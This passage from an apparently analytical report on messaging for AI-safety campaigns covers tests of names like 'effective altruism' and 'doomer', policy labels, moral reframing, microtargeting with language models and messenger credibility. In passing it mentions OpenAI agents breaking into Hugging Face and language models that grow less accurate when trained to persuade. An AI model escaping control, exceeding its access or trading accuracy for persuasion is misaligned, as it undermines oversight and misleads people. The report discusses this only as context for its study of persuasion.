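Liking an idea is also different from joining a movement or supporting a law. Each person in the third study rated the whole list, which encourages comparison, so the ratings don't show how many people would be put off by a name they saw on its own. Rethink Priorities plans to show people a single realistic advertisement and measure whether they sign up for a mailing list. It also says advocates shouldn't use this research to disguise their beliefs.

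To find out whether the results were predictable, Rethink Priorities set up six markets on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. The favourite lost in four of them. The favourites' chances, according to the markets, were 62% to 72%, so about four should have won. If those chances were right and the six questions were independent, two or fewer favourites would win about 9% of the time.

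But the questions overlapped. All four mistakes were about the British study, and in three of them the bettors overrated the terms "effective altruism" or "effective giving". Rethink Priorities also chose only questions where it already knew the difference was statistically significant. The markets are therefore weak evidence about intuition in general. They suggest that people can overestimate the appeal of effective altruism's own vocabulary, so its members have good reason to test names before adopting them.

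### How many people know the names?

Few Americans know these names. In a second Pulse survey by Rethink Priorities, of about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only about 1% showed that they really had. 5% said they had heard of longtermism, fewer than the 8% who claimed to know "globally neutral advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had made up. The poor ratings for "longtermism" are therefore mostly first reactions to an unfamiliar word.

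Among people who had heard of effective altruism, 65% to 70% viewed it positively and 20% to 28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive had promoted the movement, rated effective altruism lower. Among people who hadn't heard of effective altruism, 57% responded positively to a short description of it and 7% negatively.

For most voters, the movement's reputation probably matters less than what a campaign says about AI. It may matter more to politicians and journalists, since awareness was higher among people with more education. The movement's reputation could also spread. In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted a graphic saying it would advocate "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Many people who saw it may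 never have heard of effective altruism.

### "Doomer"

"Doomer" is a label, usually hostile, for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Some people use it only for those who think disaster is almost certain, while others use it for anyone who takes the risk seriously. Most Americans would be doomers in the broader sense, judging by the Reuters/Ipsos poll on losing control of AI.

The word "doomer" appeared in coverage of a public quarrel in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development and President Trump rejected their warnings. A CNN headline reproduced in Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity?* attributed the word to an unnamed Trump official. The headline of Basu's (2026) Axios article, *I am the Hoax Buster*, also used "AI doomers", but the phrase was Axios's own.

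In the posts and remarks that newspapers quoted, Trump himself used other words. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He also blamed "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him in a phone call that there was too much alarmism.

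The label "doomer" attacks the person who makes a claim, unlike "hoax", which attacks the claim itself. The bias-and-expertise model implies that a prediction of disaster won't persuade listeners who think the speaker would make it whatever the evidence. "Doomer" encourages listeners to attribute a warning to the speaker's temperament, even when the speaker is an expert.

People who defend the word "doomer" say they need a short name for a group with distinctive beliefs. "AI safety" also covers people who work on bias or misuse and don't expect a catastrophe. "AI pessimist" would include critics who think AI is harmful but consider a takeover absurd. Some people who fear AI have adopted "doomer", partly as a joke.

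Opponents of the word "doomer" reply that most of the people it describes didn't choose it. They also say it turns an estimate, which people might revise as evidence comes in, into an identity they feel obliged to defend. A longer description, such as "people who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone", is clumsy but makes the belief clear. Others doubt that avoiding the word would help, because they think social media would divide people into camps anyway.

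Neither Rethink Priorities' pilots nor the AI experiments in earlier sections included "doomer", so they provide no estimate of its effect on support. Researchers could give people the same warning from the same invented scientist and vary only whether the article calls her an "AI doomer", an "AI safety researcher" or neither. They should measure both her credibility and support for a specific rule, because people might think less of her and still support requiring AI companies to test their systems.

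### Names for policies

The usual names for AI policies give people different amounts of information.

| Name | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Companies must not do something | Whether the ban ever ends |
| Pause | Companies must stop for a time | How long, and what would end it |
| Pacing | Companies should move more slowly | How slowly, and who decides |
| Regulation | Government sets rules | Which rules |
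| Standards | Systems must reach a certain level | Who sets it, and whether it is compulsory |
| Guardrails | Something limits AI | Nearly everything |

AI companies have adopted the word "pacing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both used it in September 2026, although Amodei also wrote plainly that "we must slow the pace". "Pacing" sounds milder than "pause", but it also describes a weaker measure, since a company can slow down without stopping.

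When AI Policy Institute polls asked voters to choose between a policy and no regulation, 81% chose guardrails, 78% mandatory standards and 63% a temporary ban. The 3-point difference between guardrails and standards is too small to mean much, especially as the two figures come from surveys of different voters. The 15-point difference between standards and a ban is more substantial, but voters had a good reason to treat the two differently, because a company that meets the standards can continue its work and a company under a ban can't.

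The word "regulation" may be a poor choice for conservatives, who preferred specific measures in Engagious' focus groups. But a specific measure also gives people more information about what they would get, so they may not have been reacting to the word alone.

Milder words can become partisan too. In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a strong and smart president, according to the Los Angeles Times. Republicans who once found "guardrails" harmless may now associate the word with his opponents. The 81% figure predates his post, so a campaign that relies on the word should test it again.

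### Does "standards" gain 9 to 20 points?

An advocacy page, *The other side tested their message. Here’s what that costs you*, claims that the word "ban" lowers support by 9 to 20 points compared with "standards". It cites research on more than 60,000 people but doesn't name the study. The source is probably a 2023 survey about climate change by the non-profit marketing firm Potential Energy and its partners. That survey covered 57,968 people in 23 countries, according to the Institute for Public Relations.

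Yoder reports in *Most People Globally Support 'Whatever It Takes' to Limit Climate Change* that messages with the words "mandate", "ban" or "phaseout" had 9 points less support on average than messages without them. In one example, 54% of people supported "banning" gas appliances in buildings, while 74% supported requiring "better technologies" and "smart upgrades" in all new construction.

If this is the source, the figure isn't evidence about AI and doesn't measure the effect of replacing "ban" with "standards". The 9-point average compares messages that used any of three words with all the messages that didn't. The 20-point difference is between two different policies. A rule about new construction doesn't necessarily affect existing buildings, and a builder might be able to comply with a more efficient gas appliance. The advocacy page also claims the same advantage over "regulation",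 which wasn't one of the three words.

In Cipher News' *We have to talk like humans to build demand for climate solutions*, the survey team advises campaigners to talk about "setting standards" instead of bans. Standards are one of several alternatives it recommends, along with upgrades and making solutions accessible, and it gives no separate figure for standards. Climate Advocacy Lab describes later advice to replace "bans/mandates" with "standards/incentives". But an incentive is a different policy from a ban, since people can turn it down.

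The dislike of "mandate" may not carry over to AI, since *mandatory* standards did well in the AI Policy Institute's survey, though the only alternative was no regulation.

### When a new name means a new policy

The advocacy page's example shows how easily rewording a proposal can change the policy. The first draft calls for a ban on AI companies' spending on super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. The improved version calls for testing standards for AI. Someone can support testing standards without agreeing to limit political spending, so even a large rise in support wouldn't be evidence of support for the original proposal.

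A small change in wording can also raise agreement. In the 2025 Pulse survey, Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,400 people whether AI ethics, such as concern about biased algorithms and privacy, should take priority over more speculative harms. A similar number saw a version that expressed the ethical concerns without the comparison. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement averaged 1.0 for the first version and 1.4 for the second. But the second version also dropped the claim about priorities, so people who feared both biased algorithms and extinction could agree with it without choosing between them.

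Researchers can measure the effect of a name alone only if they keep the policy the same. Rethink Priorities did this in part of its second pilot, where people read the same description labelled either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction". A similar study on AI could describe one rule to everyone, such as that no company may train a system above a certain size until its existing systems pass government tests. The rule would be called a "ban" for one group, a "pause" for another and "standards" for a third.

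If about 70% of people supported the rule, the study would need roughly 3,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in support between two names. The researchers should also ask what people think the rule would do. If those who saw "standards" thought companies could keep training larger systems in the meantime, some of the extra support would come from a misunderstanding, and a campaign could lose it once an opponent quoted the rule.

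## Do messages matched to people's values, or to the individual, work better?

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the moral values of an audience inclined to oppose it, such as patriotism among conservatives. A personalised message is chosen or written to fit the known traits of a person or group, such as age, occupation or party. Both methods have worked in some experiments on other political issues. Two experiments on AI, neither about safety rules, used moral reframing to try to make conservatives more comfortable with the technology, and both failed.

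### How moral reframing works

Most of this research starts from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to five kinds of intuition. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists them as care (protecting others from harm), fairness (treating people equally), loyalty (defending one's group), authority (respecting leaders and rules) and purity (avoiding contamination). Everyone values all five to some degree, but American liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on the other three.

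To reframe an argument, a campaign first works out which values its audience holds more strongly than its own members do. It then looks for a real connection between the policy and one of those values, and rewrites the argument around that connection. The policy stays the same. Suppose that a campaign wants companies to test powerful AI systems before release. An invented message based on care and fairness might read:

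> An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill thousands of innocent people, and the poorest would suffer most. Everyone deserves the same protection. Companies should have to test powerful AI systems for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

A version based on loyalty and authority might read:

> An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could be turned against our country and the families we have a duty to defend. No company is above the law. Companies should have to test powerful AI systems for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

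Both versions name the same danger and the same rule, so an experiment could compare the values alone. If one version had been about job losses and the other about terrorism, a difference in support might only show which danger people fear more.

In Druckman's model, an attitude is a weighted sum of judgements, and reframing works by raising the score of a judgement that already has a large weight. Suppose a conservative gives fairness a weight of 0.1, loyalty 0.5 and business costs 0.4. She scores the testing rule at 0 for fairness and loyalty and −2 for costs, so her attitude is −0.8. A message that raises her fairness score to +2 moves her only to −0.6. A message that raises her loyalty score to +2 moves her to +0.2, so she narrowly favours the rule. This message doesn't have to change her values, but it works only if she believes the rule would protect her country.

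### Evidence from other issues

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested messages matched to people's values on four American controversies. Stanford News (2015) reports that conservatives found a message supporting same-sex marriage more persuasive when it fitted their own values, by describing gay men and women as proud and patriotic Americans, than when it appealed to fairness and equality. The researchers found that matched messages also worked better for persuading conservatives to support national health insurance, and liberals to support high military spending or making English the official language.

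Other researchers have had mixed results. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite a 2023 study in which reframed videos weakened conservatives' objections to face masks for at least a week. But they cite five other studies in which moral reframing failed or only partly worked. In one of these, appeals to each group's own values persuaded conservatives but not liberals.

Feinberg and Willer suggest that some of the failed messages were badly made, because a message has to stir the right moral emotions and sound right to its audience. That is plausible, but a researcher could dismiss any failure that way. A better test would check the emotions a message stirs before measuring whether it persuades.

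*Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, two studies with 4,138 people in total. The second was preregistered and used a nationally representative probability sample. People read about an invented Democrat running for president in 2020 on a platform of redistribution. In one version he justified the platform with social justice and equality, and in another with patriotism, family and respect for tradition.

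The second version won significantly more support. Most of the gain came from conservatives, as the researchers had predicted, and from moderates, which they hadn't. Moving the candidate's policies further left had only small, inconsistent effects. In the first experiment, conservatives felt no closer to the candidate's values when he spoke of justice than when he mentioned no values, so the justice argument didn't help with them, though it did no measurable harm.

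As Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla point out, these experiments changed what people read about the candidate's principles along with his argument, so his principles always matched the values in his speeches. Conservatives may have warmed to him because he seemed to be a sincere patriot. A safety group with a known history can't adopt new principles for each audience, so it might gain less from using the same arguments.

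The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* describes a Swedish-led study of 375 Americans. People reported their values, took positions on nine moral issues, including military spending and health care, and then read short arguments. Arguments about care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and tradition moved only conservatives. People's own values were a better predictor than their party of which arguments would work.

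The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small effect of loyalty arguments on liberals. Its result for care and fairness also seems to conflict with the candidate experiments, in which talk of justice didn't increase conservatives' support for the candidate. One possible reason is that "social justice" has become a slogan of the left, whereas protecting people from harm has not. If so, a safety campaign could appeal to care without sounding partisan.

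Most Republicans already support some AI rules, so a campaign for those rules that rewrote its message for conservatives could gain only a few of them and lose as many liberals. Reframing has more potential on measures that divide Republicans, such as shared safety standards with other countries. An appeal to loyalty might present those standards as a way to hold America's rivals to the same rules, but nobody seems to have tested one.

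### Two attempts with AI

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked why some people won't rely on AI and how to change that. They saw unease about AI as an obstacle to its benefits, so their aim was nearly the opposite of a safety campaign's.

Castelo and Ward first surveyed 400 Americans recruited online and found that the more socially conservative people were, the less comfortable they felt relying on AI to diagnose diseases or drive cars. The link was weak, with conservatism alone explaining 1% to 4% of the differences in comfort. In a second sample of 417 people, who considered 27 tasks, more conservative people trusted AI less for tasks with serious consequences, such as flying a plane, but not for tasks like recommending music. Castelo and Ward think that conservatives see more risk in such uses, although their data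 are correlational and fit other explanations too.

They then tried moral reframing, using arguments for AI in health care. In the first test, one group read that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity meant to match conservatives' values. Another read that AI would give people more equal access to care, an appeal to fairness. Conservatives supported AI in health care about equally after either argument (6.76 and 6.51). Liberals were clearly less supportive after the purity argument (7.07) than after the fairness argument (7.90).

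Only about 54 people in that test were conservatives, so Castelo and Ward recruited 200 more and excluded 12 who had rushed. This time the conservative argument combined purity, tradition and loyalty, and presented health as a patriotic duty. Support averaged 6.23 after this argument and 6.26 after one about fairness and care. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the difference, in standard deviations, was:

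1.96 × √(2 / 94) ≈ 0.29

A large advantage for the conservative argument is therefore unlikely, but the test could have missed one as small as the effect that warnings about AI had on support for government action.

The failure is also weak evidence about messages promoting safety rules. Castelo and Ward asked conservatives to accept something they considered risky, while a campaign for testing would offer them protection from it. That might be easier if conservatives who distrust AI also want the government to restrain it.

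In spring 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), asking separately whether AI should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". More conservative people were less supportive of both using AI and government regulation of it. Some people who dislike AI may still oppose regulating it because they dislike federal agencies more.

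O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also measured four cultural values: individualism (the view that people should look after themselves without interference), egalitarianism (a preference for more equality between groups), general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology. Their full statistical model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation, compared with 8% when these values were left out. Expected benefits from AI mattered much less, since a model in which they had no influence on support still explained 19%. This fits the mock-article experiment, where reading about AI's benefits didn't reduce support for regulation.

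That is a reason to test arguments based on values, though a survey can't show that they would work. This survey also predates ChatGPT. By 2026 majorities of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, so the conservatives O'Shaughnessy and colleagues described may have changed their minds.

Egalitarians are more sceptical than other people about many technologies, but in this survey they were more supportive of using AI. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. If so, telling them that AI can repeat old prejudices would give them new information and appeal to a value they already hold.

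### What FrameWorks tested

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the largest study of values in messages about AI, takes roughly that approach. It recommends that advocates invoke justice, explain that AI "echoes" society's biases, and give examples of harm to Black and low-income communities. The institute is an American non-profit that advises campaigns on framing, so it has an interest in showing that framing works.

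The FrameWorks Institute's evidence is older than its publication date suggests. According to its methods supplement, the institute surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023, mostly before ChatGPT was widely known. It recruited them from opt-in panels, with quotas for characteristics such as age, race and party, and randomly assigned them to read one of 32 short messages or none, with about 225 people per group. It also held six focus groups and 100 short interviews, the last of them in August 2024.

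The supplement charts the effects of some of the messages on what people believed about AI.

| Message | Belief | Change against no message |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | about −3% in both |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |
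| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

Several of these effects are small enough to need a repeat study, and some met only a looser standard of significance that the institute calls "marginal". Chance could also explain some of them. If FrameWorks compared each of the 32 messages with the control group on five outcomes, about eight of the 160 results would look significant by chance alone.

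The surveys also asked about support for specific policies, including independent audits of training data, a right to sue over harmful AI products and a new federal commission. None of the charts shows an effect on this support, which is what a campaign would most want to know about. The brief says that the justice message helped people see how biased AI harms communities of colour and people on low incomes, but it gives no figure. A campaign can conclude that people learn about bias from some of these messages, but not that the messages win support for a law.

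FrameWorks didn't test moral reframing either. Its value messages were about fairness, rights, justice and responsibility, and none was about loyalty, authority or purity. About 40% of the people it surveyed were Republicans or leaned Republican, but it doesn't report whether they responded differently from Democrats. The study therefore can't show whether justice is the best value to invoke with conservatives.

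Campaigners who worry about losing control of AI have a further reason for caution, because a definition of AI that FrameWorks recommends may reduce that worry in their audience. It describes AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In the institute's interviews and focus groups, people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured by this. FrameWorks counts that as a success because it wants to turn attention from "dystopian" fears to present injustice.

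The reassurance is also doubtful. A system can escape human control without being conscious, and the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they were aware of anything. A coalition that used both FrameWorks' definition and the Engagious script about the break-in would tell people that humans control AI, then that AI had got out of control. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, suggests using the findings to build shared understanding across a coalition. Members who disagree about catastrophic risk would have to settle that disagreement first.

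### Choosing messages for groups and individuals

The case for personalised messages rests on arithmetic. In this invented example, two equal-sized groups each respond better to a different message. The figures are percentage-point gains in support for an AI rule.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees message 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Everyone sees message 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
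| Each group sees its better message | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Matching adds one point, which makes the campaign about 29% more effective. It helps only because a different message works best in each group. If message 1 had gained 5 points in both groups, the campaign should have shown it to everyone. Coppock finds that the same information tends to move different kinds of people by similar amounts, which suggests that the same message often works best for everyone.

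The campaign also has to know who belongs to which group. Every person it misclassifies sees the weaker message and gains 2 points less, so if e is the share it gets wrong, the average gain is:

4.5 − 2e

If a quarter of people are misclassified, the average falls to 4.0. If half are, it falls to 3.5, and the campaign gains nothing from the data it paid for.

Finding out that the groups differ is harder still. Message 1 beats message 2 by 2 points in group A and loses by 2 points in group B, a difference of 4 points. Detecting it means comparing four sets of people, two messages in each of two groups. If about 60% support the rule, the number needed in each set for 80% power is:

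n = 7.84 × 4 × 0.24 / 0.04² ≈ 4,700

That is nearly 19,000 people in total. A campaign that ran a much smaller test would probably be matching its messages to random noise.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested advertisements on two American policy issues and used the results to predict which one would work best on whom. In a new experiment, they compared advertisements targeted this way with two simpler strategies, showing everyone the best single advertisement or picking one at random. The targeted advertisements were on average at least 70% more persuasive than either.

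The 70% advantage from targeting came mainly from one of the two issues, and using more than one personal characteristic added nothing detectable. The result therefore supports a simple approach, such as one message for Democrats and another for Republicans, and gives a campaign little reason to buy detailed personal data. A 70% improvement on a small effect may still be small. If a general message raised support by 2 points, a targeted one would raise it by 3.4.

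Language models make it easy to write a separate message for every person. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether personalising messages makes them more persuasive. They had GPT-4 use people's demographic and political details to write messages for them on four political issues. Among 8,587 participants, personalised messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and general messages by 6.20.

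The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.226), so it doesn't show that personal details made the messages worse. It does limit how much they could have helped. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.13 points, which gives a rough confidence interval for the effect of personalising:

−1.37 ± 1.96 × 1.13, or about −3.6 to 0.8 points

At best, then, personalising added a little under one point to a message that was already gaining around six.

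GPT-4 is an old model, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about conversations with AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising had a smaller effect than either. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which should concern anyone running a safety campaign that depends on being believed.

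People may be better than software at fitting an argument to a listener. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite a 2022 field experiment in which canvassers talked to people about abortion, listened for the moral values each person expressed and argued from those values. The conversations increased support for abortion rights. This is encouraging because it happened outside a survey, on a subject where opinions are hard to change. But unlike an advertisement, a conversation also lets people ask questions and feel heard, and it reaches only one household at a time.

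No published experiment seems to have tested whether tailored messages raise support for AI regulation. Seismic's work on audience groups didn't test this either. Until someone does, a campaign with limited money would do better to find one message that works well on most people. It could then check whether any large group responds badly, as liberals did to the purity argument for AI in health care.

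### Is it insincere?

The usual objection to moral reframing is that campaigners give reasons they don't believe. Campaigners seldom use reframing unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked people to write an argument that would persuade political opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. The others may not have thought of it, or may have found it distasteful.

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla tried to separate these explanations. They asked 249 American liberals who were concerned about the environment to imagine running a workshop for conservatives and to choose between an opening message based on liberal values and one based on conservative values, such as patriotism. The conservative message was chosen by 73%, which suggests that most people fail to use moral reframing because they don't think of it.

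People who chose the conservative message mostly did so because they expected it to work. Those who refused it wanted to stay true to their own values, and one said it felt "too disingenuous". Even people who chose it felt slightly less comfortable with it than with the liberal version, but they reported little discomfort. On a scale from 1 to 5, their negative feelings averaged 1.28 for the conservative message and 1.16 for the liberal one.

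Conservatives may be less reluctant than liberals to use reframed messages. In an earlier test by Feinberg and Willer, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives judged the reframed message more effective. Of those, 80% of the liberals and 94% of the conservatives said they would use it, or about half of all liberals and 80% of all conservatives in the test. However, the two groups were arguing about different issues, same-sex marriage and military spending, so the gap may have more to do with the issues than with ideology.

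These studies asked people to make a hypothetical choice that had no consequences for them. They don't show how an audience would react if it discovered that the speaker didn't share its values. Some of the participants' written comments suggest how an audience could find out. One liberal picked the patriotic message because he or she thought conservatives "broadly do not care" about the poor. A speaker who appeals to loyalty but feels contempt for the audience may find that contempt hard to hide.

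Other critics object to appealing to loyalty, authority and purity. Some psychologists link these values to authoritarian attitudes and don't think they deserve to be treated as moral. Others fear that appealing to them will strengthen a conservative outlook that makes people less likely to support progressive policies in general. The second worry applies less to AI safety, which has supporters in both parties and doesn't depend on turning conservatives into liberals.

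Reframing can be sincere, just as a group worried about extinction can honestly talk to parents about children. But a campaigner who appeals to patriotism would mislead people if she thought her national security argument was false, or if she contradicted it to another audience.

Voters can check this only if they can see what a campaign tells other people. That is easy when the campaign has two leaflets, but almost impossible when a language model writes a different message for each person, perhaps with claims that nobody at the campaign has read. The campaign could publish every version, but somebody would still have to check thousands of them. Personalising has added very little in the experiments with language models, so a safety group would have little reason to take that risk.

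## Which messengers do people believe about AI risk?

In polls, people say they trust some messengers about AI much more than others. Experiments can put different names on the same text and compare how far opinions move, and the most informative one on AI so far found hardly any difference between messengers.

### Whom people say they trust

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed a probability panel about AI and science in February 2025 (1,716 people) and about climate science in November 2023 (1,538 people). Participants responded to 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher scores in the table mean a better opinion.

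| Statement about | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists' credibility problem is mostly about trustworthiness, for which they scored 0.59 points below scientists in general, compared with only 0.26 points below for competence. Their lowest score was for unintended consequences, which suggests that many participants were thinking of the people who build AI. Participants weren't asked about warnings, and someone who distrusts the people who build AI could still believe an outside academic who warns about their work.

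Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. AI scientists therefore start with less goodwill than climate scientists but also face less partisan hostility. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". President Trump's attacks on warnings about AI came more than a year after the last of these surveys.

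In the Washington AI Network's May 2026 poll of 1,501 U.S. adults, 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI (*New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Apparently on the same measure, 47% trusted the general public, 41% trusted state governments and 36% trusted Congress. The network is a forum whose annual gala sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

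The network concludes that people trust scientists and don't trust the heads of AI companies, but it reports the two results differently. It says 13% trusted the company heads a lot and 34% not at all. The other 53% gave an answer in between or no answer, so the share who trusted them "a lot" or "some" could be anywhere from 13% to 66%.

The result was closer when the same poll asked people whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more. Their member of Congress was chosen by 34% and the head of an AI company by 26%, while 40% weren't sure. The heaviest AI users preferred the company head, by 44% to 34%. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict AI rules, also found that frequent users were more open to company involvement. People who knew less about AI were also more willing to rely on the companies for guidance. Company heads may therefore still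 have influence with people who know little about AI.

These questions are about who should decide, so they don't measure whom people believe. A voter might think company heads should have no say in the law and still take their warnings seriously.

### The same text under different names

Brodeur and colleagues tested the effect of the messenger directly. They recruited Americans through Prolific in 2025 and kept 2,142 after removing the fastest respondents and those who couldn't recall what the study was about. About 430 people read each of four short texts, and a similar-sized control group read nothing.

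The two positive texts said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The two negative texts warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Each text had two versions, which were practically identical except that one credited the claims to scientific research and linked to a journal article, while the other credited and linked to a news article.

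Everyone then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 41.7. The table shows how far each text moved support from that level, after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

| Text | Credited to scientists | Credited to the news | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | +7.6 | +3.3 | +5.4 |
| Positive | −2.5 | −6.0 | −4.2 |

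The evidence for each combined effect is modest. Brodeur and colleagues had registered predictions about the direction of the effects, so they used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.027 for the negative texts and 0.069 for the positive ones. The more usual two-sided tests give 0.053 and 0.138. The evidence for the 9.7-point gap between the positive and negative texts is much stronger (p < 0.001). The content of a message therefore clearly mattered, but it is unclear how much of the gap came from the positive texts and how much from the negative ones.

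The published standard errors imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the negative texts raised support by about 0.11 standard deviations. In earlier experiments, warnings about jobs and other everyday harms had effects of 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations. As in those experiments, opinions of AI changed more than opinions of regulation. On another 200-point scale, the negative texts lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, and the positive texts raised them by 21.

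It is tempting to conclude that scientists give better warnings than journalists, because the effect was statistically significant for the scientific version (+7.6) and not for the news version (+3.3). But that comparison requires a test of the difference between them. The groups were similar in size, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, the same as for each group's difference from the control group:

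(7.6 − 3.3) ± 1.96 × 3.2, or about −2 to 11 points

The result is compatible with no difference, but it makes a large one unlikely. Older research on credibility found an average source effect of 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, which would be about 18 to 21 points on this scale. With the positive texts, the news version moved opinion further than the scientific one, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

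The source significantly affected only one of the 14 outcomes, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge to a traditional one. With 14 outcomes and two kinds of text, one or two such results would be expected by chance alone.

Before reading anything, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and its trust in the news media at 47. This 27-point gap in stated trust produced little or no difference in persuasion, so campaigners who choose a spokesperson based on a trust poll may not make their message more persuasive.

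The experiment is a limited guide to AI safety, and it doesn't show that a company head and an independent critic would be equally persuasive. It changed only a few words, named no individual, and compared two fairly respectable sources. Readers may also have assumed, correctly, that the news article was reporting scientific research. People may have little reason to ask who is speaking about a familiar subject such as electricity use, but they might ask at once if they read that AI could escape human control.

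*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment in which 635 adults saw a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo in April 2026. The post came from an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science influencer, and described either a visible or an invisible risk. Zhang has released the data, but no results appear to have been published.

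Even when they are, the experiment will say little about regulation, because it measured trust, credibility and fear. It is also small. Each source had about 106 readers, so the smallest difference between two sources that it had an 80% chance of detecting is:

2.8 × √(2 / 106) ≈ 0.38 standard deviations

That is about as large as the average credibility effect in older research, and well above anything Brodeur and colleagues found.

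### Company heads and former staff

Under the bias-and-expertise model, a company head's warning about his own product should persuade listeners unless they suspect a selfish motive. They might suspect one because the warning also advertises the product's power, and because strict rules could hurt the company's rivals more than the company itself.

Opponents of regulation already encourage suspicion of safety advocates' motives. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Distrust of business may also make AI companies' warnings less persuasive. Gallup (2026) found that young adults had become more sceptical of how businesses use AI. Conservatives in the Engagious dial tests were unconvinced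 by company heads' warnings, although the tests couldn't show whether a different messenger would have been more persuasive with the same words.

Former employees know how the companies work and no longer depend on them for a salary. Jeffrey Ladish, for example, left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control. He has since appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, has criticised both the company and the safety movement, parts of which he considers too close to AI companies. A biased source would be unlikely to criticise its own allies.

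Former employees can still have personal motives, though. They may own shares in the company, have a grievance, or now run an organisation that raises money by warning about AI. The public also can't easily check what insiders claim to have seen.

Jacob Coxon's warning drew enormous attention, but the next Reuters/Ipsos poll showed no visible rise in fear of AI from the previous year's. The comparison is a poor test of him as a messenger, because many other things happened between the two polls and it doesn't separate people who had heard him from those who hadn't.

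A survey experiment could separate these possibilities by attributing the same warning to a fictional current executive, former employee or university researcher, and varying what the speaker stood to lose. If an executive persuades more people when the proposed rule would cost his own company most, the model is right, and campaigns should make that cost clear. If he doesn't, audiences may be too suspicious of companies for knowing the cost to help.

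### Academics, clergy, parents and workers

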